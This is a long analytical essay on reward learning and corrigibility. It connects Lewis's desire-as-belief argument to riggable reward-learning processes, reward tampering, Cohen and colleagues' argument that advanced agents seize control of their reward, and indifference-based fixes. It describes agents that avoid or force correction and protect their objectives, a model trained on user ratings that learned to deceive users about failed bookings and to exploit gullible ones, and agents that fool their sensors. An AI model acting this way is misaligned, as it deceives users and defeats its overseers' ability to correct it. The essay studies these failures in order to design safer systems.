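An agent that believes its training made it good is in much the same position as Hero. None of these philosophers discusses trained machines, so this example extends their arguments. Suppose the robot again has to choose between cooking for its owner and weeding, has credence 1/2 in each of R1 and R2, and thinks it is equally likely to do either job. It also believes its training worked so well that there is a 90 per cent chance its owner wanted whichever job it does. Cooking and weeding then both fail the Independence test, because C(R1 given cooking) and C(R2 given weeding) are both 0.9 rather than 1/2.

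| | Value using C(R) | Value using C(R given A) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook** | 5 | 9 |
| **Weed** | 3 | 5.4 |

The robot cooks on either calculation, but it can't expect to score 9. A robot that always reasons like this always cooks, so its cooking is no longer a sign of what the owner wants. If she wants dinner half the time, it will average 5. Weatherson's doubt about Hero applies here too, since the robot's act was good evidence only as long as the robot didn't choose it for that reason.

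The training can still help if the robot notices its inclination before it decides. Suppose a trained component suggests a job and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its suggestion is an ordinary observation, just like an answer from an owner who is right 90 per cent of the time, and following it is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Once the robot has taken the suggestion into account, its choice of act should give it no further evidence about what is good. A designer can therefore have the robot record its inclinations and require its acts to pass the Independence test given that record.

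Hazlett (2020) similarly argues in *Desire That Amounts to Knowledge* that a person can know the goodness of a thing through desire without believing that it is good. A robot's inclinations could likewise carry information that its explicit credences lack. But the robot needs an independent reason to think its inclinations are 90 per cent reliable. With credence 1/2 in each reward function, an inclination to cook is equally likely whether the training worked or was worthless and left the suggestions random, so the inclination is no evidence that the training worked. The robot's belief that its training made it good is no evidence either, if bad training would have produced the same belief.

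The robot could easily count the same evidence twice. It notices an inclination to cook and raises its credence in R1 to 0.9. It then notices that the inclination agrees with its best estimate of what the owner wants, and takes the agreement as further evidence that it was well trained, although it used the inclination to form that estimate. Its confidence would grow with every job, even if the owner threw every dinner away. Her reactions to past dinners would be a proper test of whether it was well trained.

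### Who could report "A or A is good"

Lewis's proof breaks Independence by having the agent learn exactly "A or A°", and one can doubt that an agent would ever learn this. Williams thinks this step is the natural place to resist the proof. He says that even if all learning goes by conditionalization, there may be propositions that an agent couldn't coherently learn. Weatherson also finds the step implausible, but he thinks Independence is absurd even without it, because when someone we admire makes a decision, that is evidence that the decision is good.

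The council gossip shows that people can receive such a report. The household robot would need a similar informant, perhaps an engineer who has run a copy of the robot to see what it will do this evening and has read a note from the owner. The engineer could say, "Either you will cook dinner, or the owner wants you to." If the robot had given equal credence to the four combinations before hearing this, Independence would then fail for it as it did for the resident.

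A learner whose record contains only past acts and observations doesn't normally get reports like this. The owner's wishes affect what the robot sees and hears, which goes into its record, and the record determines what it does next. Given the whole record, then, the robot's next act is no further evidence about her wishes, and Independence holds. Seeing her put a pile of papers back changes the robot's credences about what she wants without breaking Independence. The engineer's remark can break it because the remark depends on both the owner's wishes and the robot's next act. Training can also break it, if it has shaped the robot's acts to fit her wishes in ways that don't appear in the record.

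Even when the engineer makes such a remark, the record will contain only the fact that the engineer made it. Learning this fact has the same effect as learning "A or A°" only if the robot thinks the engineer was equally likely to make the remark in each of the three cases where it is true, and certain not to make it in the fourth. But an engineer who knew that the robot was going to cook would probably just say so. Even if these conditions aren't met, a remark can still break Independence if its probability depends on the combination of what the robot will do and what the owner wants.

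A language model could read an evaluation report stating that it refuses only harmless requests. Suppose that complying with a request is good if the request is harmless. If the report holds for the next request, then either the model will comply or complying would be good. A model that had given equal credence to the four combinations of complying or refusing, and of complying being good or not, would now be certain that refusing would be a mistake, and it might start complying with everything. But the report describes how the model behaved before reading it. If the model treats the finding as evidence about its past refusals, it can lower its estimate of how often harmless-looking requests are harmful without taking its next refusal as proof that the request was harmless.

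## When the agent can influence what sets its objective

An agent's acts can be evidence about what is good, but they can also change its standard of goodness. Bradley and List's decathlete shows why an agent might want to change that standard. She is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, so she hopes the scoring favours jumpers.

Suppose she expects to earn 600 points for sprinting and 900 for jumping, and the rules will double the points for one of the two. Her total would be 2400 if the jump counted double and 2100 if the sprint did. As long as she has no say in the rules, her preference between them doesn't affect what she does. But suppose the rules committee will double the sprint unless she lobbies it, and lobbying would take up training time and lower her score in each event by 50 points before any doubling.

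| | Sprint counts double | Jump counts double |
|---|---|---|
| **She trains** | 2100 | 2400 |
| **She lobbies** | 1950 | 2250 |

If she trains, the sprint counts double and she gets 2100 points. If she lobbies, the jump counts double and she gets 2250, so she lobbies. Yet under either set of rules, training would have earned her 150 points more than lobbying.

Whether the athlete was foolish to lobby the rules committee depends on whether the committee reports what makes a good athlete or decides it. In Bradley and List's example, the rules stand for the evaluative facts that settle how good an athlete someone is. A committee can only report such facts, so lobbying changes the report and leaves her a slightly worse athlete. But if being a good athlete just means scoring well under whatever rules the committee adopts, lobbying does make her a better one.

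### Asking a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when a machine has an incentive like the athlete's. The agent in the paper learns its reward function while pursuing it, so the people teaching the agent are part of the environment it acts on.

In their model, a complete history lists every act and observation from start to finish, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing acts. The learning process gives each reward function a probability after each complete history. The agent follows the policy with the highest value, where

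value of a policy = the sum, over all complete histories h, of P(h given the policy) × (the sum, over all R, of P(R given h) × R(h))

Their main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. She asks one parent, and the answer settles the question. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so every history scores 10 on the banker reward function and 1 on the doctor reward function. The learning process is the same in each row below, but its properties depend on what she expects her parents to say.

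| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

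In the bottom row, asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. Armstrong and colleagues say this is hardly learning, since the child chooses her career by choosing whom to ask. They compare riggability to the "feedback tampering incentive" in earlier work by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process, meaning that tampering would help it get more reward.

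If the parents agree, asking either of them tells the child which of two situations she is in. A process is uninfluenceable when the environment fixes the probability of each reward function and the history only supplies evidence about the environment:

P(R given h) = the sum, over all environments E, of P(R given E) × P(E given h)

The agent can't change which environment it is in, so the probability of each reward function, averaged over everything the agent might observe, is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable.

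The middle row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks her mother and hears "banker", the banker function becomes certain while this environment remains possible, so by the formula the banker function must be the right one in this environment. If she asks her father instead and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes the doctor function the right one in the same environment. Both can't be true, so the answers she gets aren't evidence of any fact about which career is right for her.

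### What a riggable agent will give up

Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty to the bottom row, so that asking the mother loses 1 point on both reward functions, perhaps because she is hard to reach. The child still asks her, for a score of 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would leave the child with the doctor function and a score of 1. Like the athlete, the child has chosen an act that scores worse than the alternative on every reward function she might end up with. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*.

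They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows its best policy. They also prove that any riggable process is one substitution away from doing so. Keep the process as it is, but replace the reward functions in a way that preserves weighted averages. For some such replacement, the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Applied to the child in the bottom row, the replacement in their proof gives these scores:

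| | Score if she asks the mother | Score if she asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward function she gets from the mother** | 1 | 2 |
| **Reward function she gets from the father** | −1 | 0 |

She gets the top row and a score of 1 if she asks the mother, and the bottom row and a score of 0 if she asks the father, so she asks the mother. But on each reward function, asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother.

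A riggable agent may behave well with its present reward functions, because the theorem concerns only some possible replacement for them, which designers may never make. But designers do revise reward functions, and if the learning process is riggable, passing tests with the old functions gives little assurance about how the agent will behave with the new ones.

Like the say-so agent, a riggable agent can be coherent, so Lewis's theorem doesn't help identify it. If we average the rewards that the possible reward functions give a complete history, weighting each function by its probability after that history, we get one fixed number for the history, and the agent maximizes the expectation of that number. Armstrong and colleagues note that one can't tell from this combined reward function whether the learning process behind it is riggable, so a designer has to examine the process itself.

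They also prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. The construction has to preserve only the *expected reward function*, which scores each history by the probability-weighted average of all the reward functions. For the middle row of the parent example, it gives:

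| What the parents would say | Reward function in the constructed process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor |
| They disagree | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 3/2 × doctor − 1/2 × banker |

Suppose the mother says "banker". The father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and averaging the top two rows gives the banker function. So the child behaves as if she were learning a fact about her parents. But if both parents would say "banker", her constructed objective penalizes her for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent suggested. The theorem guarantees that an unriggable agent acts like an honest learner of some objective, but that objective may not be one its designers intended.

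### The gridworld runs

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the example in a grid of twelve squares. Money is one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope is one step south. The father is one step away and the mother is two. Reaching the money scores 10 on the banker function, and reaching the stethoscope scores 1 on the doctor function. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from both scores. If the agent asks neither parent, its learning process assigns each function a probability of 1/2.

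The researchers trained the agents by *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the value of each act in each situation by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1000 times. They compared the ordinary agent with one whose reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked, and they counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its score by its own process | Its score by the mother's answer | The comparison agent's score |
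|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the agent can already predict that the mother will say "banker". It walks over to ask her anyway, because its learning process counts only answers it has received. Asking her reduces its reward by 0.4.

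When both parents would say "doctor", the agent can predict that too, and it avoids asking. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would score 0.7. If the agent doesn't ask, its objective still counts as undecided, and the money is worth half of 10, less 0.1 for the step, so it takes the money for a nominal 4.9. Under the reward function that either parent would have given it, this scores −0.1.

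*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same fault in an example named after Eddie Izzard's "Cake or Death" sketch. An agent assigns probability 1/2 to cake being good and 1/2 to death being good, and it can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that if it asked, someone would tell it "Cake is moral". It would then bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its undecided values, so it stays silent and kills three people. The agent correctly accounts for how its values would change, unlike one that judges its future acts by its present values. It goes wrong because knowing what the answer would be doesn't affect its values until it asks.

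In the third row, the agent goes to the father because he is closer, with no bias towards banking involved. Half the time the parents agree and it averages 5.2, and half the time they disagree and it scores −0.3, for an overall average of 2.45. That figure depends on the stipulation that the mother is right. If the researchers had made the father the authority, the ordinary agent would have looked wise. But it would have asked the nearer parent in either case, and its designers presumably don't want distance to decide which parent it follows.

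The runs are small enough that a reader can check the final scores by hand. They show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies without anyone programming it to avoid questions or choose a convenient adviser.

### From Independence to unriggability

Unriggability is closely related to the Independence condition in Lewis's proof. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss Lewis, so the derivation here extends their work.

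Independence, applied to acts, requires that no act change the probability of any reward function. Extend this to whole policies, and require it at every stage of a run. Pick any stage and any two policies the agent could follow from there, and let p(R) and q(R) be the probabilities that R ends up as the reward function under each. The expected reward functions are then

the sum, over all R, of p(R) × R, and the sum, over all R, of q(R) × R

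If p(R) = q(R) for every R, these are the same. When this holds at every stage and for every pair of policies, the process is unriggable by definition.

For the converse, suppose the process is unriggable, so the two sums are equal. Subtracting one from the other gives

the sum, over all R, of (p(R) − q(R)) × R = 0

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the differences p(R) − q(R) add up to 0. Reward functions are *affinely independent* when none of them is a weighted combination of the others with weights adding up to 1. In that case, the sum of the reward functions weighted by these differences can be zero only if every difference is zero, so p(R) = q(R) for every R, and Independence holds at every stage.

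Any two distinct reward functions are affinely independent, so the two conditions are the same for the child choosing between banking and medicine. With three reward functions, the conditions can differ. Suppose a third function gives every history a score halfway between its banker and doctor scores. If asking the father always led to this compromise, and asking the mother led to banker or doctor with equal chances, the expected reward function would be the same either way, so the process would be unriggable. But asking the mother instead of the father would lower the probability of the compromise from 1 to 0.

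Independence can also fail for different reasons. A well-trained robot's act can be a sign of what its owner already wants. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this, because an act carries no evidence about the environment until an observation follows it. In their model, an act can change the probability of a reward function only by influencing which function the agent gets. A designer who finds that a real system's acts fail the Independence test must still find out whether those acts are evidence of the system's objective or influence what it is.

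Lewis's proof relied on the fact that ordinary news can destroy Independence, and such news can destroy unriggability in the same way. One example is the child who gives equal probability to all four combinations of answers. Before she asks anyone, a neighbour tells her, "Either your mother would say 'banker' or your father would say 'doctor'." This rules out one combination and leaves three, each with probability 1/3.

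| | Before the tip | After the tip |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of "banker" from the mother** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Chance of "banker" from the father** | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Value of asking the mother** | 5.5 | 7 |
| **Value of asking the father** | 5.5 | 4 |

The child now has a reason to avoid her father. If the model had included the neighbour's tip as a possible observation, the process would have counted as riggable from the start, because unriggability must hold after every partial history. A designer who tests for unriggability should therefore include every kind of evidence the machine might receive, not just the answers to its official questions.

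If the child knows that her parents agree, no tip about what they would say can have this effect, because the tip must change the chance of "banker" by the same amount for both parents. This holds only if the learning process takes the tip into account. The gridworld agent that took the money without asking knew that its parents agreed and knew what they would say, but its learning process didn't use that knowledge.

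### Reversing the objective without changing the odds

An agent that satisfies Independence at every stage may still be able to manipulate its objective. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays and what it gets rewarded for. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward if white doesn't win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the two rewards but not the sides.

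The probability that the agent's reward depends on white winning is 1/2 whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But if it presses the switch, it is rewarded for failing to win if the coin lands heads and for losing if it lands tails. Losing on purpose is much easier than beating a good opponent, so if the agent's chance of a reward in an honest game is 1/2, pressing the switch might raise it to nearly 1. The agent has then completely reversed what its designers meant it to do, even though Independence still holds.

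The switch makes a difference once we condition on the coin. Given heads, the probability that the agent's reward depends on white winning is 1 if the agent leaves the switch alone and 0 if it presses the switch. Armstrong had described a similar case in 2015. The cake-or-death agent can now make either three of one thing or one of the other, but it doesn't yet know which is easier to make. If it stays undecided between the two values, it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it expects to be told that the moral value is the harder one, it expects only 1 from asking, so it doesn't ask. Cake and death are still equally likely to be moral.

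Armstrong's remedy is to make the requirement conditional on every fact h. In the notation used for Lewis's theorem, it becomes

C(R given h and A) = C(R given h), for every act A, every reward function R and every fact h

Armstrong calls the unconditional requirement "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with the rule that a Bayesian can't expect evidence to shift its credence in a particular direction. He believed the conditional version was new.

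Lewis's argument shows that the conditional version is too strong as it stands. Armstrong cites Lewis's work on causal decision theory but not his papers on desire-as-belief, so this application is also an extension. Let h be the proposition "the agent does A, or R is right", and suppose the agent gives equal credence to the four combinations of doing A or not and R being right or not. As in the bypass example, C(R given h) is then 2/3, but C(R given h and A) is 1/2. No agent can meet Armstrong's requirement for every h if it is unsure about both A and R and gives some credence to both being false.

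Armstrong wondered whether the requirement might be too strong to be useful and suggested that one might have to restrict h. A natural restriction is to let h include only facts about the environment that the agent's acts don't affect. This blocks Lewis's proof, which needs an h that combines a claim about what the agent will do with a claim about which reward function is right. The restricted condition still rules out the chess switch, since the agent's acts don't affect how the coin lands. It also rules out the child's choice between parents who might disagree, because what each parent would say is fixed before she asks.

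If the condition holds for every complete description of the environment, then the probability of each reward function depends only on the environment and not on the agent's acts, so the process is uninfluenceable. Designers who want to prevent manipulation should therefore check for influence in each possible environment separately, because influences in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged over environments, as they do for the coin.

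Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process that humans can modify at run time is almost certain to be riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

### Agents that investigate their reward signal

A designer might try to avoid those definitions by sending the agent a reward signal and letting it learn from experience what the signal means. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent might then pursue the signal itself. They give a short account of the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

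"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number the camera sees as its reward. All the agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper, reject the box hypothesis and try to maximize the number the camera sees.

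Good's theorem explains why such an agent would run the test. Suppose the box shows 0.6 every day, the agent expects to run for another 10,000 days, and it has credence 0.01 in the camera hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, holding up a card marked "1" would gain it 0.4 a day, or 4000 in total. Its expected gain is therefore 0.01 × 4000 = 40, while it might lose one day's reward of 0.6 by running the test.

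Cohen lists five assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. First, the agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human can. Second, it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Third, it doesn't start out thinking the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis. Fourth, it loses little by testing the two. Fifth, it can gain enough power to secure its reward against human interference. On these assumptions, Cohen and his coauthors expect the agent to keep using energy to make the camera's reading ever safer from people and asteroids, until none is left for humans to live on.

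Unriggability offers no protection here. Which hypothesis is right depends on how the engineers connected the camera, and holding up a card doesn't change the connection. The agent's learning on this question is therefore uninfluenceable, and it reaches a true conclusion about its reward. But the designers cared about the box, and they made the camera's output determine the reward. The household robot's objective, by contrast, is what its owner wants, so it could recognise that a card with a forged message from her is not evidence of her wishes.

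Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to some agents. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, so the program would never use a move to test the more complicated theory. The argument is stronger for a machine that already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and people to do its job, because the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to that model.

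One could also train the agent on examples of tampering and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He grants that enough such measures might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like people to investigate whether that would work.

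A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward. One of Cohen's interviewers points out that a program trained to play Mario needn't have any notion that a training process is rewarding it. Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, without necessarily giving the program the aim of scoring well. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few of us try to leave as many as possible.

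Cohen answers that evolution is a slow, rather dumb optimizer that can learn only from what has happened. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test policies on imagined situations and quickly discard those that missed opportunities for reward. He also thinks that an agent too closed-minded to reconsider its goal would be less capable. If the prize in a video game has always been on the right, a good agent should notice when the prize moves to the left and its usual behaviour stops earning reward.

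This is a reasonable prediction about agents that keep receiving rewards while they work. It is weaker for a system whose training has finished, and Cohen acknowledges that an agent that no longer sees its reward can't run the test. He expects such agents to be of limited use for some tasks. How far his argument applies therefore depends on whether developers build agents that keep learning from reward during use.

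### Language models and their users' ratings

Language models can learn to influence feedback without any explicit theory of where it comes from. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with other language models playing the users, which rated its replies. The researchers then retrained it on the replies with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

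The conversations began from about 128,000 different starting points in four kinds of situation:

| Situation | Why honest replies could lose approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | the user wants support for a harmful habit | to encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | the booking tool has failed, and the user can't see this | to claim success or discourage the trip |
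| Advice on a risky act | the simulated user enjoys the act and then rates later replies more highly | to leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | the user holds a strong opinion | to agree, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model had gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some cases of advice on risky acts. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, which avoided the bad rating it would have received for admitting that the booking had failed. The gridworld agent similarly avoided its parents because a truthful exchange would have lowered its score.

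The researchers then made only some users in the therapy conversations exploitable, by giving them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users appeared independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

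The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from that data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed these situations to reward bad behaviour, and they call the feedback in the risky-advice conversations unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real users would reward manipulation. It does show that only a few would need to do so for the model to learn it, though this evidence comes from one small model from 2024.

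Such a model is a value learner only in a loose sense. Its training objective in the experiment, high ratings, was fixed from the start, and the method did not require it to hold credences about what users really wanted. When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models produced distorted justifications for whatever the training had rewarded.

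The model, users and developer together are a better candidate for a value learner than the model alone. A developer who trains on ratings treats them as evidence about which replies are good, but the model's replies also influence the ratings. If the developer accepts every thumbs-up without accounting for this influence, the whole system makes the same mistake as an agent that believes an answer it forced. The mistake is in how the developer interprets the ratings, so it can happen even if the model has no beliefs about its own objective.

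## Designs that remove the incentive, and what each gives up

A developer who trains a language model on users' ratings could correct for the model's influence by estimating what the users would have said if the model hadn't influenced them. Armstrong and colleagues generalize this idea by having the agent pursue the objective it would have learned under some other policy. Other designs use the actual feedback but change how the agent values it, so that the agent gains nothing by steering it.

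### What would have been in the envelope

Suppose engineers tell an agent to maximize the reward function they sealed in an envelope an hour ago. Nothing the agent does can change that function, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximize whatever function is in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write that function itself. They could instead tell it to maximize the function they would have put in the envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own function in the envelope, but doing so gives it no evidence about what the engineers would have written.

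To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy D. In each environment E, the probability of a reward function is then

P(R given E) = the sum, over all complete histories h, of P(h given D and E) × P(R given h)

The last term is the old learning process. The agent's actual actions and observations now matter only as evidence about which environment it is in, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the old one was riggable. The comparison agent in the gridworld worked this way, with walking to the mother as its default policy.

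*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the method to a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later it serves at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and two-thirds of customers look their age group. The robot loses 1 point of reward each time it asks for ID. A human checks 1 per cent of customers, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. The robot gives everyone a wristband, because it then expects 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.5 if it gives them only to people who look adult.

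The remedy is to reward the robot at the bar according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. The robot doesn't have to follow that policy, which would be a poor one because it carries a penalty of 1 per customer. Under this reward, serving someone who looks too young is worth about 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, even if the robot has given that person a wristband.

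To work out what would have happened, the robot first uses its observations to infer the initial conditions, in this case whether the customer is an adult. It then predicts what the default policy would have led to from there. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to make such predictions if the causes of human feedback are stable and work the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. An ID check easily meets that condition. It is harder to predict what a user would have thought of a reply if she had never talked to a chatbot, and an agent with no data on such users would have to guess.

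The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that people wouldn't have made under the default policy. Suppose a robot cooks dinner for its owner for a month, and she realises that she would rather cook for herself. She would never have found this out if the robot had stayed idle, so telling the robot doesn't change its objective. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is no use to people who want actual control over the agent.

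For that purpose they suggest counting the robot's bar earnings only for customers whom a human has checked. The robot can't affect who gets checked, and it can't tell whether a check took place unless it receives a fine, so it has to treat every customer as possibly one of the 1 per cent who are checked. But a robot that learned that the checkers had gone home would no longer care whom it served.

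Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic repair, which adds, after each act, the reward function needed to bring the agent's expected reward function back to what it would have been under the default policy. The repair can be applied to the say-so agent, which could force the answer "R1" with a one-button message. Cooking again scores 10 under R1 and weeding 6 under R2, and an ordinary question is equally likely to get either answer.

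| Default policy | Objective after the one-button message | After she answers "R1" | After she answers "R2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-button message** | R1 | 3/2 × R1 − 1/2 × R2 | 1/2 × R1 + 1/2 × R2 |
| **Ordinary question** | 1/2 × R1 + 1/2 × R2 | R1 | R2 |

In the top row, the agent cooks even if she answers "R2", because cooking scores 5 and weeding scores 3 under the mixed objective. The agent gains nothing by forcing her answer, but only because her answer makes no difference. In the bottom row, forcing the answer leaves the agent with the average of the two functions, and an honest answer has its proper effect. Both versions are unriggable according to the algebra, so the designer can't use it to tell them apart.

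### Paying the agent to change its mind

Armstrong proposed compensation in his 2015 paper. An agent is maximizing a utility function u when a signal tells it to switch to v. Its new utility function is

v − E(v given the switch) + E(u given no switch)

The agent gives up what it expects to gain from v and receives what it would have expected from u. The signal has a very small chance of failing, so that "no switch" is always possible.

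Suppose the household robot is pursuing R1 and its owner may send a message telling it to pursue R2. Under R1 it would cook and score 10; under R2 it would weed and score 6. If it counted the score on whichever function it ended up with, it would sacrifice up to 4 points to stop the message. With compensation, its new function is R2 − 6 + 10. Weeding now scores 10 and cooking scores 4, so it weeds, and it expects 10 whether or not the message arrives.

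Armstrong and O'Rourke emphasise that designers can do this without understanding the reward function, which is an advantage with complicated systems. They also apply it to the concert robot, when the robot switches from a wristband objective to a bar objective after it has dealt with the door. The compensation cancels whatever the extra wristbands would have earned at the bar.

But an agent that gains nothing by blocking the message also gains nothing by receiving it. If keeping its phone charged lowers the robot's utility by 0.1, the robot will let the battery run down. Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, and might build other agents without that machinery.

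The robot will also ruin its future work for a tiny gain now. Suppose burning the garden tools would improve dinner by 0.1, and the robot is almost certain that the message to weed is coming. If it keeps the tools, weeding is worth 6, and the formula subtracts 6 and adds 10, for a total of 10. If it burns them, weeding is worth 0, and the formula subtracts 0 and adds 10.1, for a total of 10.1, so the robot burns the tools. Armstrong calls this a feature, because indifference requires it, but he grants that it may be undesirable.

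Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the compensation isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new objective. If the formula subtracted 99 per cent of the 6, the robot would expect 10.06 after the message and 10 without it, so it would have a small reason to bring about the message.

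Lewis's theorem doesn't bear on any of this, because the message changes the values the robot gives to complete histories, not its credences.

### Cutting the path to the reward

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to find out which things an agent has reason to influence. A diagram has a point for each act, each state of the world, each reward and the reward function in force at each moment. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first can affect the second. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's acts to a reward the agent is maximizing. Whether the agent does have a reason then depends on the probabilities and the sizes of the rewards.

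In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but they have mistakenly installed a reward function that rewards rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself by standing on certain squares. An ordinary agent's actions affect its later reward function, which in turn affects its reward, so its best policy is to set the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collect everything.

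One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent score future events by its present reward function. This removes the arrow from its later reward functions to the rewards it is now maximizing. But if the agent foresees that a later reward function will guide its later acts, its present act can still affect the reward by changing that function and, through it, those acts. The agent then protects its present function. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The frozen agent, which would accept a loss to avoid hearing its owner's answer, is of this kind.

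The other version plans as though its present function will guide all its later acts, even when it won't. In its plans, later functions have no effect on what it does, so it has no reason to change or protect them. The user stands on its direct route, so it walks past her, gets corrected and then gathers diamonds. It would not have gone out of its way to find her. It may also undo its own work, pushing rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out after a correction.

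These results depend on easily missed assumptions, such as that other agents cannot inspect the agent's reward function. If they can, the agent may want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Alternatively, the reward can depend on what the user really wants, which no arrow in the diagram reaches from the agent's acts. Her answers and corrections then affect the agent's reward only by informing its later acts, so its only reason to influence them is to make them more informative. The household robot that averages over pairs of histories and reward functions has this design.

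Such an agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from its own data how corrections relate to wishes, and the designer has to specify that. If the household robot's designer had assumed that its owner was equally likely to put a pile back whatever she wanted, the robot would have learned nothing from her corrections. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent eager for information might interrogate its user by force. A truthful answer about dinner was worth 3 to the robot, so it would wake its owner to get one unless its reward functions gave her sleep a value above 3.

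An agent may also deceive the sensors that feed its reward function, as Cohen's agent did by holding a card in front of the camera. In the grid version, the agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its lens. Bill Hibbard's remedy, which Everitt and colleagues adopt, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest image. The agent knows where the pictures came from, so it doesn't believe the diamonds are real. However, the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. If two numbers record the agent's confidence in "diamond" and "rock", and retraining swaps their order, the same function will reward the opposite behaviour.

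### Correction while the agent runs

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent learning about a fixed objective can plan for later updates, unlike an agent that ignores later changes, but may also disregard some of those updates. The choice between cooking and weeding shows this trade-off across all the designs. The robot has credence 1/2 in each of the two reward functions, R1 and R2. The counterfactual version takes the ordinary question as its default, and the versions that use compensation or the present reward function start from the average of R1 and R2.

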